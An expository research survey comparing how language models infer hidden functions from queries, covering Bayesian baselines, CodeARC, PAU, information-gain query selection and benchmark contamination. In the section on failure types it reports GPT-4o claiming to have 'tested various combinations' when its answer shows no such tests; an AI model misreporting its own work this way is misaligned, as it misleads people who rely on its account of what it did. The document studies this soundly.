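FIND's scores compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, but they don't measure how much either model could have learned from the outputs it received. A wrong description may mean that the interpreter misread good data, or that the data were not enough to determine the rule. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) addressed this by giving the same data to a language model and to a statistical program that comes close to making the best possible use of it. They also tested whether a language model learns more when it chooses its own queries. Their main interpreter was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and all the models they scored date from 2024 and early 2025.

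### Three families of hidden rules

The first family consists of 100 programs that turn one list of numbers into another. They come from *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024), which tested people on them. One easy program repeats every element, so [9, 2] becomes [9, 9, 2, 2], and nearly everyone worked it out within three examples. A harder one returns the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements. About half of the participants never found it.

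The second family consists of 46 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, usually ones that follow a simple pattern. For example, the language AⁿBⁿ contains strings of As followed by the same number of Bs, such as AB, AABB and AAABBB. Many of the 46 come from *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022), which used them as simplified models of patterns in human language, such as the need for a "then" after every "if". An interpreter queries a language by submitting a string and learning whether it belongs to the language.

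The third family uses an equation from economics for the usefulness, or utility, of a basket of goods:

U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the quantity of good i in the basket and aᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and r controls how easily one good can replace another. There are two to six goods, and the interpreter has to find the weights and r. The function takes two baskets and returns only which one has the higher utility U, or that they tie.

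This makes the choice of baskets important. Suppose there are two goods with equal weights. If r is 1, ten units of each good are worth the same as 20 units of one good and none of the other. If r is 0.5, they are worth as much as 40 units of one good. Comparing (10, 10) with (30, 0) would therefore distinguish the two cases, because the second basket is worth more if r is 1 and the first is worth more if r is 0.5. Random baskets are often less useful. When one basket has more of every good, it is worth more whatever the weights are, so the answer adds no information. This happens in half of random comparisons with two goods and in an eighth of those with four.

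None of the three families has noise or planted exceptions, so they leave out the complications that FIND added on purpose.

### How the Bayesian learner works

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of candidate rules and a degree of belief in each, called its prior probability, which is higher for simpler rules. After each observation, the learner multiplies its belief in every candidate by the probability that the candidate gave to that observation. It then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. In symbols, where H is a candidate and D is the data:

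P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) · P(H)

A small invented example shows why Bayesian learning is powerful. Suppose the learner considers only two candidates, "some As, then some Bs" and "some As, then equally many Bs". The first is simpler, so the learner initially considers it ten times as probable as the second. Suppose also that there are between one and eight of each letter and that all the strings a candidate permits are equally likely. The first candidate permits 64 strings and the second only 8, so the string AABB has a probability of 1/64 under the first and 1/8 under the second. Observing it multiplies the odds in favor of the second candidate by eight. After two strings with equal numbers of As and Bs, the odds favor the second candidate by 6.4 to 1, and after four, by about 410 to 1.

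The learner abandons the first candidate, even though no string contradicted it, because four strings in a row with as many Bs as As would be a remarkable coincidence if any number of Bs could follow the As. This reasoning lets Yang and Piantadosi's program learn a language from valid strings alone. It also explains why more data keeps helping, even when it only repeats a pattern the learner has already noticed.

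In practice, there are far too many candidates to list, so practical learners search for good ones and approximate the result. Geng and colleagues used a different published learner for each family, including Rule and colleagues' for list programs and Yang and Piantadosi's for formal languages.

The test problems favor these learners. The learners set an upper limit on performance only if the true rule is among their candidates, which Geng and colleagues state as a critical assumption. Rule and colleagues also chose most of their 100 problems to exercise the reasoning techniques built into their learner, an advantage GPT-4o lacked. This makes the size of the gap between GPT-4o and the Bayesian learner hard to interpret, but finding that only one of them improves with more data would still be informative.

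### Levelling off at ten observations

In the first condition, GPT-4o received 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 random observations and then had to state the rule. For the languages, the observations were always valid strings. In the second condition, it received 10 random observations and then had 5, 10, 20 or 50 rounds. In each round it could submit an input, submit an input with a predicted output to check the prediction, or stop. An earlier version of GPT-4o graded the descriptions of programs and languages from 0 to 10. For the equations, the score was 1 minus the root-mean-square error of the estimated weights and r.

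With very few observations, GPT-4o beat the Bayesian learner on programs and languages, perhaps because it had learned common patterns in training. But its scores peaked at about 10 observations and stayed roughly level up to 100, while the Bayesian learner kept improving in all three families.

For the equations, ten observations don't exhaust what there is to learn. With four goods, weights that are positive multiples of 0.1, and r between 0.1 and 0.9 in steps of 0.1, there are 84 possible sets of weights and 9 values of r, or 756 equations. Ignoring ties, nine choices between two baskets can distinguish at most 512 equations, and ten can distinguish at most 1,024. Identifying the equation would therefore take about ten comparisons even if they were perfectly chosen, and many more if they were random. GPT-4o stopped improving while later observations could still have helped narrow down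 the equation.

When GPT-4o could choose queries, its scores kept rising with the number of rounds in all three families but stayed below the Bayesian learner's. In one printed run, the language was AⁿBⁿC²ⁿ, which has equal numbers of As and Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o's first hypothesis was that the numbers of As and Bs could vary independently. It submitted strings with unequal numbers of As and Bs, was told they were invalid, and corrected its description.

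The random observations could not have provided that evidence, because they included no invalid strings. For the languages, part of the benefit may therefore come from a new kind of data rather than from clever choices. Adding random strings labeled valid or invalid would make the comparison fairer, but it might not help much, since random strings are nearly always invalid. Of the 4,096 strings of twelve As and Bs, only one belongs to AⁿBⁿ. An interpreter that started with no examples would have the same trouble as GPT-4 had with FIND's neurons, so the interpreter depends heavily on the ten valid strings it is given at the start.

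GPT-4o's scores also depended on what it wrote between queries. Geng and colleagues let it reason in writing once every five queries and compared several formats. The scores appear to be out of 100.

| What GPT-4o wrote | Programs | Languages | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| Its current hypothesis in words | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| Its current hypothesis as Python code | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
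| A free analysis of the data and a hypothesis | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

Unexpectedly, writing Python hurt performance most in the family where the hidden rules are programs. This may be because code forces the model to specify every detail of a rule before it has evidence for them, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### The same queries, secondhand

Choosing queries could help a model because the queries produce more informative data than random inputs do, or because the process of choosing them helps the model refine its ideas. Geng and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a *yoked* design, which psychologists had used to study human learning. One learner chooses the queries, and a second learner receives the same queries and outputs.

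In the yoked condition, GPT-4o received the queries it had chosen in another run, but not the reasoning that had accompanied them. It did worse in all three families than when it made its own queries. Since the data were the same, they cannot account for the whole benefit of choosing queries. Geng and colleagues also gave the chosen queries to the Bayesian learner and concluded that they were not more informative in general.

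The rest of the difference may not come from choosing queries alone, because the yoked condition also removed the written analysis along the way. In the table above, adding this analysis raised GPT-4o's score on languages from 24.1 to 34.7, with the model choosing its own queries in both cases, which suggests that analysis alone matters a good deal. A cleaner test would show the yoked model the same results in the same order and let it record its hypotheses as it went. A later benchmark, *ExplorationBench* (2026), included a control of this kind, and choosing queries helped in one of its two test environments but not in the other.

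There is also a more ordinary explanation, which is that a query is most useful to a learner with the hypothesis it was meant to test. Suppose the hidden language is AⁿBⁿ and the first run already suspects this. It submits AAB, learns that the string is invalid, and grows more confident. A second run receives this result but suspects that the rule is "As followed by Bs, with an even total". AAB has three letters, so the result supports that wrong idea just as well. The string AABBBB would refute it, but the first run may never have submitted it. (A Bayesian learner can avoid such wasted queries by picking the one that it expects to narrow down its candidates most.)

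This would fit the results Geng and colleagues got when they gave GPT-4o's queries to another model, Llama-3.3-70B. Llama did about as well as it did with random observations, or slightly better, but consistently worse than with its own queries. Earlier studies had found that people also get limited benefit from experiments that someone else designed.

### What the scores reward

The grading instructions for programs give five points for a correct implementation and five for simplicity. Read literally, they allow a short but wrong program to earn five points and a correct program with unnecessary steps to lose almost five. The more sensible instructions for languages give three points for generating the right examples, five for the correct rule and two for simplicity, but no simplicity points if the rule is completely wrong.

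The error measure for equations has a different weakness, which is that it can give bad answers high scores. In one of the printed failures, the true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with r at 0.4, and GPT-4o answered 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with r at 0.5. Every number is wrong, yet the answer scores 0.85 out of 1 if the error is averaged over all five numbers. Someone who ignored the data and answered 0.25 for every weight and 0.5 for r would score 0.86. Small differences in score can therefore separate a good answer from a worthless one, and a high score means little without a baseline like this.

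Geng and colleagues also wrote a ten-point rubric for equations that counts exact matches. The same answer would earn about 2 points on it, one for having the right number of weights with the right total and one for being simple.

### Overcomplication and overlooking

To find out why GPT-4o failed, the researchers took 20 answers per family that scored below 2 out of 10 in the condition without queries. Two human experts sorted these answers into two types. In *overcomplication*, the model reads too much into the data and proposes a needlessly complex rule. In *overlooking*, it neglects the evidence or settles for a generic description.

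For programs, 17 of the 20 failures were overcomplications. For equations, 16 were cases of overlooking. For formal languages, 8 were overcomplications, 11 were cases of overlooking, and one fit neither type. With so few cases, the difference between 8 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

In one overcomplicated answer, GPT-4o proposed that a program sorts a list and then returns the third element, when the program actually returns the third element without sorting. The first observation GPT-4o received refutes its proposal, because the input [97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51] gave the output [5], but the third-smallest number is 51. GPT-4o therefore overlooked evidence here too, so the two labels are less distinct than one would infer from the counts.

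The grading may have inflated the count for programs. A simple wrong answer can keep its points for simplicity and stay above the cutoff of 2, but a complicated one loses those points too and counts as a failure. Answers for equations have a fixed form, so there is little room to overcomplicate them.

The equation with the wrong weights was one of the cases of overlooking. GPT-4o wrote that it had arrived at its numbers after "testing various combinations", but its answer shows no such tests. Geng and colleagues print six of the comparisons the model had seen, and its equation gives the wrong preference for the first. In another, one basket has more of every good, so any weights would have given the right answer.

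GPT-4o failed on one of the languages by giving a vague description, similar to those that passed FIND's three-choice test. Every string in the language is three copies of a shorter string, as in ABABAB. GPT-4o described the strings as repeated patterns of As and Bs, which is true but omits that the pattern appears three times.

Choosing queries helped with both types of failure, but how the benefit changed with difficulty depended on the domain. On programs, it shrank as the number of operations increased. On equations, it was larger in the harder cases, and on languages it was similar at all levels. A plausible reason for the difference between programs and equations is that the interpreter has to come up with a complicated program before a query can test it, whereas an equation's formula is already known and each well-chosen comparison narrows down the numbers in it.

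### Predicting outputs without stating the rule

Geng and colleagues also used a second scoring method, functional evaluation, in which GPT-4o saw the observations and predicted the outputs for new inputs without writing down a rule. As the rules became more complex, these scores followed the same trend as the description scores on programs. On languages and equations, the two trends diverged over part of the complexity range.

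This is not surprising for equations, because questions normally have only two possible answers, so guessing is right about half the time, and GPT-4o's wrong equation gives the correct preference in five of the six printed comparisons. Functional evaluation also differs from FIND's method of running an interpreter's code. It measures what the model can predict from the data, perhaps by analogy with similar examples, so it can't show whether a reader of the model's description could make the same predictions.

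### Other models, and a game where queries did not help

In repeats of the main experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, choosing queries helped in nearly every combination of model and family. DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, showed signs of continuing to learn from additional random observations, but it did not significantly outperform the other models. The levelling off at ten observations may therefore be specific to models like GPT-4o, and current models may not share it.

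In a fourth task, however, a board game with a hidden winning condition such as "three in a column", GPT-4o's own queries did not improve its descriptions. Each query consisted of a board position, a move and, optionally, a prediction of the next position. Geng and colleagues suspect that this was too many steps for GPT-4o to design a revealing test.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) gave frontier models input-output pairs from functions on the numbers 0 to 15. As the evidence grew, the models became more certain and moved toward the right class of function, as a Bayesian learner would. Their probabilities were much less accurate than those of a model trained specifically for the task, but the two were not measured in the same way.

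*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) compared passive and active learning on hidden programs that play games such as poker. The interpreter watches a program play and tries to write code that makes the same moves. In active learning, it can also write opponents that steer the game toward informative positions, though it cannot choose positions freely. Writing opponents improved results in 16 of the 20 combinations of four models and five games, but the average gains were small and went mainly to the stronger models. On a scale where 0 means identical moves, GPT-5's average distance was 0.15 with its own opponents and 0.16 without them, while GPT-5.4-mini gained nothing on average. GPT-5 designed opponents to survive long enough to expose the program to more varied positions, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often submitted one that never moved.

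## Hidden Python functions and the choice of the next query (CodeARC)

Geng and colleagues' programs all turned one list of numbers into another. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides a more varied test, with 1,114 Python functions that people wrote to solve programming exercises. The interpreter gets only inputs and outputs and has to write a program that behaves identically to the hidden function. Testing software then searches for an input on which the two differ.

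### Exercises without their instructions

The functions come from three public collections that pair written tasks with code solutions. APPS, which includes competition-level problems, supplies 905 functions. The other 209 come from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and are mostly entry-level. Wei and colleagues kept only the code, which averages 9.5 lines per function and never exceeds 74 lines. One version of the benchmark gives the interpreter each function's original name, which can reveal what the function does ("is_palindrome", for instance). In the anonymized version, every function is named "solution".

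The interpreter starts with ten examples whose inputs GPT-4o wrote. It can then make up to 20 queries and call the checker twice. If its first program fails, the checker returns an input that exposes the failure, and the interpreter can investigate further before submitting its final program.

### A checker that reads both programs

CodeARC uses *differential testing*, which compares two programs by looking for an input that makes them behave differently. A fixed test set, such as the ten strings on which FIND runs an interpreter's code, stays the same whatever mistake a submitted program contains. Suppose a hidden function treats numbers above 1,000 in a special way and the submitted program doesn't. A fixed test set with no number above 1,000 will never reveal the difference, but a checker that reads the hidden code can find the condition and try 1,001.

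In outline, Mokav, one of CodeARC's two checking tools, gives a language model the code of both programs and a record of how they ran on an input where they agreed. The model proposes an input on which their outputs might differ. Mokav runs both programs on it and tries again if the outputs match. In its own evaluation, *Mokav* (2024) found an input that produced different outputs for 81.7 percent of 1,535 pairs of programs. Finding no such input is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that two programs are equivalent, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs.

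The checker can also seem too strict. In a run that Wei and colleagues print, the hidden function returns True if all the items in a list are different. The interpreter made ten sensible queries and submitted a program that compares every pair of items. The checker found the counterexample [1, 2, 3, 4, [5, 6], [5, 6]]. The submitted program returns False on this input, but the hidden function crashes because it puts the items into a Python set, which can't contain lists. After receiving the counterexample, the interpreter switched to a set and passed.

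"Checks whether all items are different" would have been a good description of the function from the start, and the crash is probably an accident of how someone wrote the code. But it is also a real exception, of the kind that FIND had to add artificially. Someone who only wants the general idea can ignore the crash, but a programmer who wants to replace the function needs to know about it.

### Counterexamples helped more than queries

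Wei and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from early 2025. The table shows the success rates of five of these models, in percent, and the average number of examples they used on the anonymized functions, including the ten they started with.

| Model | Anonymized | Original names | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7 | 59.5 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3 | 49.8 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8 | 39.0 | 24.6 |
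| GPT-4o | 28.7 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8 | 11.0 | 29.3 |

OpenAI's o3-mini performed best of the 18 models. These scores date from early 2025, and Wei and colleagues' online leaderboard lists only the same 18 models.

Across both versions of the benchmark, o3-mini's first program reproduced the ten starting examples for 67.6 percent of the functions but passed the checker for only 38.9 percent. About 42 percent of the programs that fitted all ten examples were therefore wrong on other inputs. These figures don't show how much stricter the checker is than a good fixed test set, because the interpreter was given those ten examples beforehand and a fixed set would use new ones.

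By the end of its runs, o3-mini had succeeded on 56.1 percent of the functions, 17 points more than with its first programs. A single counterexample from the checker apparently helped it more than up to 20 queries of its own. When Wei and colleagues allowed it no examples beyond the first ten, it still succeeded on 51.3 percent.

Ashok, Thomason and May (2026), in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, object that the checker relieves the interpreter of the two hardest parts of the task: finding revealing inputs and knowing when to stop. A researcher studying a real neuron has no such checker.

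### The same kind of task in words

Ashok and colleagues' own benchmark, PAU, has 741 hidden Python functions and no checker. The interpreter starts with two examples, chooses how long to keep querying the function, and then describes it in words. A language model grades the description from 1 to 5. A second model, without access to the function, turns the description into code, and the testers run that code on inputs that exercise nearly every branch of the original. FIND's string functions lacked a test of this kind. Code written from the true descriptions gave the right output only 73 percent of the time, so even an accurate description can score well below 100 percent on PAU's test.

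The best model, which the paper calls Claude-4-Opus, got a grade of 1 or 2 on more than 45 percent of the functions. Most models did not do significantly better with queries than with the two starting examples alone. Ashok and colleagues had an AI agent classify the failures of the three strongest models. It attributed 48.7 percent to insufficient exploration and another 43.3 percent to the model accepting a description that its own data contradicted. For example, one function returns True only if a capital letter follows a lowercase one. Claude-4-Opus had seen it return False for "ABC" but concluded that it checks for "at least one uppercase letter". GPT-4 had made the same kind of mistake in 2023, when its code for the tanh function contradicted the result of its first query.

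Simpler rules are no longer very difficult for models. Ashok and colleagues used their own setup to test Gemini-3-Pro on the 80 distinct list programs from Geng and colleagues' study, and it got a perfect grade on 87.5 percent of them.

### Realistic functions that a model may remember

FIND's generator can produce new functions at any time, whereas CodeARC and PAU contain functions collected from public sources. The collected functions are more realistic in some ways, since they take many types of input and their exceptions arose naturally. But they are short exercises without noise, and a model may have seen them in training.

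Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, searched the training data of StarCoder, a family of open models for code, and found 10.8 percent of the exercises in APPS there. StarCoder-7B's success rate was 4.9 times higher on those exercises than on the rest. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four recent models one HumanEval exercise at a time and let them keep writing after they had solved it. Two of the models went on to write out other HumanEval exercises word for word, with the official solutions. One reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval and the other 74 percent, while the remaining two each reproduced less than 10 percent. HumanEval+, which has the same exercises in a revised form, supplies only 7 percent of CodeARC, and none of the four models reproduced as much as 10 percent of MBPP.

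In both studies, the models were given the wording of the exercises. A CodeARC interpreter gets only inputs and outputs, so it must first recognize the exercise from those. A distinctive exercise may be easy to recognize. In one HumanEval exercise, the input is a phrase such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and a total number of fruits, and the output is the number of mangoes. A model that had memorized this exercise could probably identify it from a single example. Comparing scores with and without the original function names doesn't measure recall, because a name like "is_palindrome" also helps a model that has never seen the exercise.

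Ashok and colleagues argue that the low scores are only more surprising given that the models may have seen these functions before. That is fair, but if a later model did very well, it would be hard to tell how much of its score came from memory.

### Picking the query that best divides the candidates

The models in these benchmarks choose their own queries, and often not very well. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use the language model only to propose programs and inputs, and leave the choice among those inputs to a formula. Their algorithm works as follows:

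1. A language model writes a sample of possible inputs, 64 in the main experiments.
2. The model under test reads the starting examples and writes 64 candidate programs. The algorithm discards any that don't reproduce the examples.
3. The algorithm runs the remaining candidates on all the sample inputs and groups those that agree on every one. A group's probability is its share of the candidates' total weight.
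4. It calculates which sample input has the highest expected information gain and submits that input to the hidden function.
5. It discards the candidates that predicted a different output and rescales the probabilities. If one group now has more than half of the total, the algorithm submits a program from that group. Otherwise it returns to step 4, first requesting new candidates if too few are left.

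Candidates in the first batch all have equal weight, so a rule that the model proposes many times starts with a high probability. The algorithm weights candidates in later batches to correct for the extra examples the model had seen when it proposed them. The algorithm works roughly like the Bayesian learners in Geng and colleagues' study, except that a language model determines which rules are plausible.

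*Expected information gain* is the amount by which a query should reduce uncertainty about which group is right. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Because each candidate predicts exactly one output, the gain depends only on how the probability is divided among the predicted outputs:

gain = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the total probability of the groups that predict the output y.

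Suppose the only starting example maps [5] to 5. The candidates fall into four groups, which return the largest element (probability 0.4), the first (0.3), the smallest (0.2) and the last (0.1).

| Query | Largest (0.4) | First (0.3) | Smallest (0.2) | Last (0.1) | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 4] | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| [9, 2] | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| [2, 9] | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
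| [3, 9, 1, 5] | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.85 |

The query [4, 4] has a gain of 0 bits because all four groups give the same output. The query [9, 2] separates the first two groups from the last two, dividing the probability into 0.7 and 0.3, so its gain is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.88 bits. The query [2, 9] separates the first and last groups from the middle two. Each side has a probability of 0.5, so the gain is exactly 1 bit. If the sample contains an input like [3, 9, 1, 5], on which all four groups differ, the algorithm will choose it over these three.

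Suppose it doesn't, and the algorithm chooses [2, 9]. If the output is 9, "largest" and "last" remain, and their probabilities rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. If the output is 2, "first" has 0.6 and "smallest" has 0.4. In both cases one group has more than half the probability, so the algorithm stops after one query. If the original probabilities were accurate, it will submit the right program 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent after [9, 2].

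The same measure can also grade queries an interpreter chose on its own. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can discover hidden visual rules and uses the measure to judge how informative their proposed examples are.

### How many queries the algorithm needs

Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of queries, T. Let p be the initial probability of the group that contains the hidden function, and suppose that p is at most one half. Suppose also that every answer is guaranteed to supply at least γ bits. Then

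T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. If p is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and every answer supplies at least one bit, the algorithm stops after at most 20 queries. A guaranteed bit means that no output had a probability above one half, so each answer eliminates at least half of the total probability and the right group's share at least doubles. Nineteen doublings bring it from 2⁻²⁰ to one half, and the twentieth takes it past the threshold.

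A query often guarantees less information than its expected gain, because the most likely output is also the least informative. The query [9, 2] has an expected gain of 0.88 bits, but it has a 0.7 probability of returning 9, which would provide only 0.51 bits. If every query guaranteed only 0.51 bits, the limit would rise from 20 to 37.

The bound limits when the algorithm stops but doesn't ensure that its answer is right. It submits a wrong program whenever a wrong group fits all the answers and started with a higher probability than the right group. In the example, if the hidden function returns the last element, the query [2, 9] gives 9 and the algorithm submits "largest". The proof also assumes exact probabilities over all possible programs, which 64 candidates can only approximate.

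### The cost of finding a rare exception

An exception in a program can be much harder to find with random queries than FIND's finite corrupted intervals, which each cover 2 to 8 percent of the range. If the exception affects one input in 100, an interpreter needs 299 random queries for a 95 percent chance of hitting it. If it affects one in 1,000, the interpreter needs about 3,000, which is a hundred times CodeARC's budget.

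Choosing queries by information gain can avoid this problem. If one candidate has the exception and another doesn't, a single query on an input the exception affects shows which is right. The number of queries then depends on how plausible the exception seemed beforehand rather than on how many inputs it affects.

However, the language model must first propose a program with the exception, and the sample must contain an input where the exception applies. If the exception affects one input in 1,000, a random sample of 64 inputs has only a 6 percent chance of including such an input. Without one, the two candidates agree on the whole sample, so the algorithm puts them in the same group and cannot tell them apart. A sample of 3,000 inputs would usually include one. Every candidate would then have to run on far more inputs, but the algorithm would still query the hidden function on only the few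 it selects.

### Gains on CodeARC, and where they came from

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on the anonymized functions with six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They compared it with CodeARC's standard agent, in which the same model chooses the queries and decides when to submit. Both were limited to 30 examples. The agent could also call the checker twice, while the algorithm submitted one program without calling it.

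The algorithm improved accuracy most for Olmo3-7B with ten starting examples, from 11 to 33 percent. It reduced the number of examples used most for Qwen2.5-7B with one starting example, from an average of 19.5 to 9.0. Ministral-8B did worse with the algorithm than with the standard agent.

The next table gives the percentage of functions solved from one starting example. In the "no queries" column, the algorithm submits a program from the largest initial group.

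| Model | Standard agent | No queries | Random queries | Most informative queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.4 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.3 | 15.9 | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0 | 21.7 | 35.3 | 33.5 |

Queries clearly help, but choosing the most informative inputs, rather than drawing them at random from the algorithm's sample, makes little difference to accuracy and saves only about one example per run. For Olmo3-7B, more than half of the improvement over the standard agent comes from writing many programs and submitting one from the largest group, without any query. The agent was also a weak baseline for this model. It submitted only 0.9 programs per function on average, so it must sometimes have submitted none.

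The choice of queries matters so little because the algorithm makes very few of them. Runs that end with a program use 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the one at the start. In 13 to 49 percent of runs, depending on the model, no candidate fits all the answers. Counting each of these failed runs as using the full 30 examples reproduces the published averages almost exactly. The average number of examples therefore mostly measures how often the model fails to propose a suitable program, rather than how well the algorithm searches.

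The algorithm stops early because the language model's probabilities are miscalibrated. The largest initial group contains the hidden function far less often than its probability implies, so a wrong group can easily pass the one-half threshold after a query or two. Depending on the model, 34 to 63 percent of all runs end this way. Chan and Cotterell note that the probabilities might suit the programs people usually have in mind better than they suit CodeARC's exercises.

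Better queries don't help if every candidate program is wrong. On a subset of 100 functions, accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew from 2 to 256, and was still rising at 256, since a larger batch is more likely to include a correct program. Each additional candidate takes more computing, and the algorithm already generated about 110 programs per function in the main experiments. The algorithm also needs the probability that the model assigns to each program, which companies with closed models may not reveal.

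## What the suites cover and what they leave out

The table compares the suites of hidden functions. PAU is Ashok and colleagues' collection of 741 Python functions.

| Suite | Input | Noise | Exceptions | Who picks the queries | Answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASC's text modules | Short text | In one condition | None | A fixed procedure | A phrase | Accepted words, corrected by a person |
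| FIND, numeric | One number | 15% of functions | 15% of functions | Interpreter | Words and code | Average error of the code |
| FIND, strings | One string | None | None | Interpreter | Words and code | Exact matches; three-choice test |
| FIND, neurons | One word | None added | None | Interpreter, makers or both | Words | Three-choice test |
| FIND, relations | A word or name | None added | 50 of 75 functions | Interpreter, makers or both | Words | Three-choice test |
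| Geng and colleagues | Lists, strings or baskets of goods | None | None | Chance, then in one condition the interpreter | Words or numbers | Model's grade, or error of the numbers |
| CodeARC | Python values | None | Only those in the original code | Interpreter, after ten examples | Code | Search for an input where the programs differ |
| PAU | Python values | None | Only those in the original code | Interpreter, after two examples | Words | Model's grade; code written from the words |

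FIND is the only suite with exceptions deliberately built into its functions, and an interpreter can miss most of them and still score well.

### What the suites have in common

All the rules are short. Most of FIND's take a line or two of code, and CodeARC's are programming exercises. The functions are also easy to query. An interpreter can send a hundred numbers to a FIND function in one call, and CodeARC sets its limit of 20 queries by choice, not because the functions take much computation to run. An experiment on a real component often takes more preparation, such as writing two prompts that differ in one respect and deciding at which word to measure the difference.

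None of the suites tests the choice of what to describe, because their makers have already chosen the functions. Someone studying a real network must first choose a unit to describe, such as one neuron, a group of neurons or an attention head (a component that moves information from one word to another), and a good description of the wrong unit may be useless.

### Responses that depend on context

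A real neuron may respond to a word in one sentence but not in another. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 had described as responding to the word "most" and to words related to comparison. The neuron fired in a sentence containing "most people" but not in "She is the most talented artist in the group".

FIND's neurons can't respond to a word differently depending on its context, because they receive one word at a time and "most" always produces the same output. With SASC's three-word phrases, a function could respond differently to "for most people" and "the most talented", but its response couldn't depend on an earlier sentence.

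A suitable test function would take a paragraph and return 1 if it contains the word "bank" after a mention of a river, and 0 otherwise. An interpreter would have to keep "bank" fixed and vary the text around it. It could query every word in a 10,000-word vocabulary, but not all 100 million ordered pairs. The function would need only a few lines of Python, so this gap would be easy to fill.

### Many unrelated concepts

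Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. FIND includes 60 neurons that respond to two concepts and none that respond to more. A tester could make a harder function by adding lines to the hidden prompt so that it responds to chess, dams, poetry, cryptocurrencies and arachnids.

When a neuron has more concepts, an interpreter trying words at random finds a plausible answer sooner but takes longer to find a complete one. For example, if each of a neuron's five concepts has one related word in every 200, the interpreter finds its first related word after 40 tries on average, compared with 200 for a neuron with one concept. It needs about 457 tries on average to find at least one word for each of the five.

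If the items on the three-choice test covered the five concepts equally, a description that named only chess would still score about 4.7 out of 10, and Schwettmann and colleagues would count it as a success.

### Behavior with no short description

Every planted function has a rule, so an interpreter never has to report that it found none. A tester could easily make a function without a rule by tossing a coin once for each of the 193 member states of the United Nations and having the function return 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The only full description of that function would be the list of results.

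An interpreter that assumes there is a rule will probably find one. Suppose it queries eight countries and tests 100 unrelated properties, such as having a coastline or a king. Each property has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight outputs, so the chance that at least one matches is about 32 percent. With 20 countries, that chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. A careful interpreter could therefore determine with fairly few queries that none of its hypotheses work.

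FIND would give a system no credit for saying that a function has no simple rule. A judge who reads that description has to guess among the three choices, and the instructions call for a simple description anyway. A system can also avoid stating a definite rule by using vague wording. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons. One was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both.

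A function without a rule would also test whether an interpreter's confidence is informative. OpenAI's scores were not a useful warning of inaccuracy in the 300 explanations that Huang and colleagues checked, where the correlation between an explanation's score and its accuracy on their own test was −0.1. However, all 300 had scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect.

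### Memory of earlier inputs

The functions in the table have no memory. Apart from random noise, their output depends only on the current input. Many other systems also respond to earlier inputs, and *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 text games with invented rules, includes one. In the game "Model Auditor", the player investigates a machine whose inputs each have three possible values.

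Li and colleagues build the machines from four mechanisms:

- GATE compares the current inputs with a threshold.
- MIX adds values and wraps around at three, so 2 + 2 gives 1.
- HOLD stores a level that moves up or down within fixed limits.
- ECHO passes on its input one step late.

ECHO alone can mislead an interpreter used to FIND. If the inputs are 2, 0 and 0, ECHO returns 2 at the second step and 0 at the third, so the same input produces two different outputs. In a FIND function, that would be a sign of noise. To understand ECHO, the interpreter has to test sequences of inputs and reset the machine between them.

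The player has 40 probes and then predicts the machine's outputs over a ten-step exam, with no feedback until the end. Even a single three-valued input allows 59,049 sequences of that length, so the player can't try them all. The machine's two outputs depend on a shared hidden state, which a player who models each output separately may miss. Each episode uses a new machine, so the player can reuse only its method from earlier episodes.

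Agents can do this well, but the results depend heavily on their tools. Claude Opus 5 averaged 92.9 out of 100 in Claude Code and 88.0 in OpenCode, which both let a model write and run programs. It averaged 6.1 in a more rigid setup that gave it the full record of earlier episodes. Kimi K3 averaged 90.0 in OpenCode and 65.7 in the rigid setup. The best human player averaged 19.2, but humans were not allowed to use code.

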